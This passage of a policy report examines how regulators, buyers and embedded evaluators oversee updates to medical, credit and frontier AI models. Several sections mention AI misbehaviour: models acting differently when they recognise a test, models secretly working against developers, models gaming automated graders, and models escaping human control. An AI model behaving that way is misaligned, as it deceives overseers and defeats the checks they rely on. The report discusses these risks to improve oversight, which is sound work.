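Comparing each update with the original version stops the device from becoming much worse than it was at the start, but the device can still lose later improvements. FDA recommends comparing with both the original and the last version, which slows this loss but doesn't prevent it. Feng and colleagues recommend comparing with every approved version. A manufacturer could write this stricter rule into its plan, since one of the questions in FDA's appendix mentions "previously validated versions, including the original version".

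Losses could also build up from one product to another. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an older device. The 2022 law requires the comparison to use the older device as it was before any changes under its plan, which prevents a competitor from relying on a degraded version. But if the changed device later gets through a new submission, competitors can compare their devices to that version.

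### An error budget

A company that proposes enough bad updates will eventually get one approved by luck, so Feng and colleagues also limit the total risk. In their simulations, the significance levels of all the tests in a window of 15 rounds can add up to at most 20%. A company could run four tests at 5% each, for example. To test more updates, it would have to wait for old tests to drop out of the window or use stricter tests, which also make good updates harder to approve.

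In a second form of the policy, a company earns more budget by proving that a new version of its algorithm is better than the best one so far. Feng and colleagues reward only proven improvements because a company could otherwise switch back and forth between two equally good versions to collect approvals.

They simulated several rules with a margin of 5 points. In the first scenario, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated between sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared), so two such updates lower both by 1.25 points. In the second scenario, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In the third, every proposal was a large improvement.

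| Rule | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: final sensitivity | Large improvements: average sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Compare with the last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Approve everything | Useless in the end | 71.1% | 79.0% |

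Each simple rule does badly in at least one scenario. The rule with the error budget is never the best, but it avoids the worst losses in the first two scenarios. It loses about 2 points in the third because good updates have to wait longer for enough evidence.

These results assume that patients stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues simulated changes over time that kept altering which version was better, their careful rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. It had approved versions that looked good only when they were tested. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), also warns that the earlier guarantee holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, while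 automatic rules handle the updates in between.

### Test data wear out

Every update needs a test, and good test data are expensive. The researchers report that none of Fibresolve's 300 test patients were in the training data. But if the company keeps testing updates on these patients, it will gradually learn which changes help with them in particular.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) proposes limiting this by telling the developer less about each result. If the developer learns only whether a version passed, ten tests can produce at most 1,024 sequences of answers. The tester can then apply a standard multiple-testing correction that covers every path the developer might have taken. Successive versions tend to resemble each other, and the paper's methods use that similarity to keep the correction from being too severe.

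Developers increasingly use language models to grade the answers of other models, and may pick whichever version gets the best grades. That version may have learned to get high grades without becoming safer for patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for these automated graders, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of every change they are used to select, even when a plan covers the change. In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, FDA asks how to evaluate a supervising machine but does not say what evidence a change needs if an automated grader selected it.

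### The EU AI Act

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that the US leaves these rules to sector-specific agencies, whereas the EU uses one general law, the AI Act of 2024, to cover systems that keep learning. The Act classes many consequential uses, including credit scoring and hiring, as "high-risk" and requires providers to assess whether a high-risk system complies before selling it.

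The provider has to repeat this assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes to it and its performance do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) omits this condition and summarises the rule as if it exempted every system that continues to learn.

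The AI Act's approach to planned changes resembles FDA's, but FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can use it. For credit scoring and hiring, the AI Act lets the provider carry out the assessment itself, so no outsider has to approve its list of planned changes. The provider is also the first to decide whether an unplanned change affects compliance. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, so a credit bureau could argue that a retrained model with a somewhat larger gap between groups still complies.

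The Act gives authorities more to examine after a change has been made. A high-risk system must automatically log events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for a lending audit that requires data on who defaulted, though other laws may require a bank to keep its records longer. The provider must keep the technical documentation, which includes a description of relevant changes, for ten years. It must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and report serious incidents.

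Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and the data used to train and test the system. They can get the source code only if they need it to check compliance and have found tests based on the other material insufficient. Access to the source code does not necessarily include a learned model's parameters. Where the Act requires an outside body to assess a system, that body can ask for the trained model and its parameters under similar conditions. The Act does not expressly require a provider to keep a working copy of each old version, though an auditor would need one to measure the effects of an update.

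Few of these duties apply yet. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The rules above on modifications, logs and access to source code concern high-risk systems, so for now a credit bureau can retrain its model without a new assessment under the Act. It must still follow data-protection and anti-discrimination law.

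A system already on the market when the new duties begin generally falls under them only once its design changes significantly. A provider with an old, inaccurate model therefore has an incentive to leave it alone and avoid the duties.

### Software updates in cars

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, deals with a similar problem in vehicles. It applies to new cars in the EU and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. A carmaker must show an approval authority that it has a reliable process for managing updates. It then receives a certificate, which it must renew at least every three years. For every update, the carmaker records which vehicles and systems are affected and whether the update changes anything the authority approved, such as the steering or brakes. If so, the carmaker must seek the authority's approval again before releasing the update.

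The carmaker gives the approved software an identification number, which an inspector can normally read through a standard socket in the car. The number must change when an update affects the approval. A register lists the software versions behind each number, along with data for checking that nobody has altered them. This resembles the register of model fingerprints described earlier, except that the inspector reads the number from the product in use without having to ask the company. Before installing an update, the carmaker must tell the driver what it is for and how it will change the car. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or to a safe state.

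A credit regulator could easily copy the number and the register, but not the test for when a new approval is needed. The vehicle authority already has technical requirements for brakes, so a carmaker can check whether new software meets them. Most countries have no agreed maximum for the difference between two groups' false-positive rates, so a credit regulator would first have to choose one or use the original model as the standard, as the FDA does.

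### Delay and unchecked change

Reviewing every update protects people from bad ones but makes them wait for good ones. Suppose a good update to a diagnostic tool would detect 40 more patients a month, and a bad one would miss 40 more. Review takes *m* months and stops every bad update. Without review, *d* months pass before anyone notices a bad update and reverses it. If a share *q* of proposed updates is bad, review saves more patients than it costs when

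*q* × *d* > (1 − *q*) × *m*

If review takes six months and a problem would otherwise take two years to notice, review is worthwhile when more than 20% of updates are bad. If good monitoring would reveal the problem within three months, the threshold rises to 67%. Babic and colleagues' preference for monitoring therefore makes sense where somebody can measure outcomes quickly.

Perhaps nobody is tracking whether medical devices gradually become less accurate after release. *AEGIS* points out that a gradual decline in accuracy is not a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it. Long delays in noticing harm are a reason to test updates before release, in medicine as in lending.

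A change control plan tries to avoid the choice by keeping the test but removing the wait. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes it as the standout feature of the FDA's system for this reason. Such a plan works best for routine, foreseeable changes, such as retraining on more data of the same kind. It helps less with a newly discovered fault, because the plan may not cover the repair. If the manufacturer then has to apply for permission, it may leave the faulty version in use while it waits. A regulator could offer a faster review for such repairs.

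Approval is only one source of delay. Many hospitals, for example, were slow to replace Epic's original sepsis model. The low number of plans suggests that many manufacturers either do not expect to change their models often or find a plan too much trouble. Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity but could not identify what was holding manufacturers back.

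## How buyers and supervisors can oversee a provider's changes

No US agency approves credit scores in advance the way the FDA approves medical AI. Bank supervisors have relied on banks to check the scores they buy. A buyer can also write its own checks into the contract. Since autumn 2026, two AI companies have agreed to let outside assessors work on their premises.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

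In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of relying on models. They told banks to treat a purchased model much like one of their own. Banks were to get evidence from the vendor of how it had built the model, test results, and a statement of the model's limits. If the vendor withheld the code, banks were to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the scores responded, and on comparing the scores with those of other models.

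RiskSpan, a consultancy that validates vendor models for banks, says it often has to work without the code, the development data, adequate documentation, interviews with the developer, or a clear account of what the custom settings do. A validator in that position has little more than the bank's own records and queries to the model.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same guidance.

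| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information from the vendor | The bank should require development evidence, test results and limits | The bank should develop an understanding of the model's design, data and performance |
| Vendor's own monitoring and updates | The bank should expect the vendor to monitor the model, disclose the results and update it | Not mentioned |
| Bank's monitoring of a purchased model | Yes, using the bank's own outcomes | Yes |
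| Changes to a model | The bank should validate material changes | The frequency and scope of changes affect how and when the bank validates |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Loss of the vendor | The bank should have a contingency plan | Not mentioned |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion, since the text predates them | Excluded |

Neither text requires a vendor to announce an update, so a bank that isn't told about one has to detect it through its own monitoring. SR 26-2 still includes that monitoring, including comparing scores with what borrowers later did, but the bank learns those outcomes late. Once the bank knows about the update, it can stop using the score, though it may have no replacement.

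The new guidance also defines model risk more narrowly. The 2011 letter referred to "adverse consequences (including financial loss)", while SR 26-2 refers to "adverse financial consequences". Suppose an update raises a bank's profits but also leads the bank to reject more people in group B who would have repaid. Under the newer definition, those rejections are a model risk only if they might cost the bank money, for instance through a lawsuit. Anti-discrimination law still applies, but model validators may no longer see it as their job to look for the problem. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance.

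SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. A 2021 rule had already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for not following guidance. Many banks treated SR 11-7 as compulsory anyway, and could tell a reluctant vendor that their examiners would ask for the test results, but that argument is now harder to make.

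The new text is less demanding than the old one on purchased credit scores, even though credit scores are among the models that matter. There is still a reasonable case for the revision. Reviewing every model yearly takes staff time that a bank could spend on the few models that matter, and the new text calls for more rigour where a model affects more business. According to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, the new text also puts the quality of a review ahead of strict organisational independence.

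The guidance also has gaps in its scope. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If a bank replaced its scorecard with a language model that reads applicants' bank statements, the guidance would not cover the new model, and the bank would have to rely on its general risk practices. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Vendors may also dispute that such guidance applies to their products. Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company, told banks in *Banking Organizations and Validation of Vendor and Other Third-Party Products* that it did not build financial models and that SR 11-7 therefore did not cover its products.

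### Terms a buyer can ask for

A contract can supply what the guidance leaves out. For the lender in the running example, four terms would do most of the work:

| Term | What it might require | What the lender faces without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The provider describes any change that could alter a score 60 days ahead, and gives each version its own number | It learns of the change from its own tests, after applicants have received new scores |
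| Test access | During those 60 days, the new version scores any old applications the lender sends | It has to wait for new applicants |
| Logs | The provider records the inputs, score and version for each decision, and keeps them for three years | It may be unable to show which version scored a person |
| Return | The old version keeps running for six months after the switch, and the lender can go back to it within a day | It can only stop using the score |

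Notice of an update is much less useful if the buyer can't test the new version. Suppose the lender needs about 630 people from each group to compare the two versions, as in the earlier example, and gets 300 applications a month from the smaller group. Collecting enough new applications would take more than two months. With test access, the lender could run stored applications through the new version and compare the results with their old scores in an afternoon.

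A notice term that covers only "material" changes lets the provider decide which changes qualify, as Colorado's new act will. Requiring notice of any change that alters a score on an agreed set of test applications is safer, because both sides can check whether a score has changed. The contract also has to let the lender show its results to auditors and regulators, or the usual confidentiality clause will stop it from disclosing a bad result.

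A provider cannot reasonably be expected to run a different version for each of a hundred customers. A fixed overlap largely avoids this problem, because the provider then has to support only two versions for part of the year. Urgent security repairs need an exception, with notice afterwards. The right of return also needs a limit, because a lender that never has to update could keep a version that has become inaccurate, as many hospitals did with Epic's first sepsis model.

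### Public purchasing

The White House's budget office set some terms for US federal agencies' AI contracts in memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025 and applied to new solicitations from that autumn. It told agencies to make sure they could monitor a purchased AI system's performance throughout the contract, and to guard against dependence on one vendor, for example by ensuring that they could move their data and models elsewhere. It also called for vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components. The office added requirements for language models in December 2025, in memorandum M-26-04, and left the earlier memorandum in place.

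The notice term covers new features more clearly than ordinary retraining. A vendor that retrains an existing benefits-fraud model on last year's cases could argue that it has added no new feature. The memorandum is also addressed to agencies, so a vendor must give only the notice its contract requires. An agency that wants notice of retraining should therefore write that into the contract.

European public buyers can start from voluntary model contract clauses for high-risk AI, which provide for technical documentation, automatic logs and audits by the buyer. These grew out of clauses that the city of Amsterdam wrote for its own purchases.

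### Who can insist

A national government can refuse to buy from a vendor that rejects its terms, but a small credit union that needs a widely used score usually has to take the standard contract. In 2023 guidance on outside suppliers, the US banking agencies advised banks in a weak bargaining position to work out what risks the contract leaves them with and whether they can accept those risks. The agencies added that banks may do better by negotiating as a group. Clauses shared among buyers also help, because a provider that keeps getting the same request may find it easier to grant it to everyone.

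Some buyers have more power than they use, such as the public agencies that never asked their contractors for records about prediction programs. Other buyers are limited by what their vendors' own suppliers will promise. The vendor of a hiring tool cannot safely promise an employer 60 days' notice of a change if the company that hosts its language model promises the vendor only two or three weeks.

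Even a powerful and well-informed buyer may not object to an update that harms applicants. The lender in the running example might test a new version, see that it raises profits and widens the gap in false-positive rates, and accept it. Contract terms give the buyer evidence of the harm, but applicants benefit only if the buyer cares about the harm or someone else can demand to see the evidence.

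### METR at Anthropic

An assessor who works inside the provider can watch a change being made, whereas a buyer learns of it no earlier than the provider's announcement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished AI model just before release comes too late: the model may already have done harm inside the company, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures and monitoring, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The second reason also applies to a credit score, because testing the finished score doesn't show how carefully the provider checked it.

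Existing arrangements cover general-purpose AI models and the danger that people lose control of them. None covers decisions about credit or jobs, although some hiring tools run on models from the same companies.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Jurkovic, Hua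 and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that, under the earlier terms, Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

On 5 November, METR published its first large assessment, which studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

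The access revealed a discrepancy that no outsider could have found. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An assessor inside a scoring company could similarly compare the provider's internal test results with what it tells lenders about an update.

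Readers cannot check most of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and the assessment lists what METR could and could not discuss. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

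A British House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A defendant's expert can show secret source code to a judge under a protective order, but METR has no comparable way to show its evidence to Parliament.

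### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and the OpenAI passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

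| Assessor | Question | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, for six people over four months |
| METR | How did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward? | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
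| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception? | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and transcripts, for six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training? | The model's internal calculations |

An assessor who can compare checkpoints sees an update in progress, earlier than any customer or regulator in the other arrangements, but is more restricted in using that knowledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. If it found a fault in a model before release, it could not warn the companies about to build products on it.

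OpenAI sees each report in advance and may ask to redact confidential information or delay publication. Apollo's terms rule out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, though OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind it. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has a similar right and will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down.

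None of this amounts to the access an employee has, as Transluce acknowledges. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks people should still welcome the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily.

No assessor at either company can stop a release. Transluce comes closest, because it has the right to take its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has had the power to delay releases since 2024.

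### Independence from the host

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors leaves out their legal powers. Bank examiners can demand a bank's records, and the bank cannot dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and adds that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

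He was writing in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto and before METR published findings that were in tension with the company's public report. Those findings are some evidence that METR will contradict its host, but they are not a hard test, because Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions and lost little by their publication. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but an assessor that depends on access still has a reason to protect that access. Goodfire's position is different because the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

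Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Better terms would not solve this problem. She worries that talk of "auditing" is premature while the public has to rely on judgements it cannot inspect.

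An assessor inside a credit-scoring company would have an easier task. She could publish how many decisions an update changed in each group, and the provider would have little reason to redact that. Her position would be stronger if a regulator chose her and only the regulator could dismiss her. She would also need to stay longer than the six weeks of Transluce's pilot. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.
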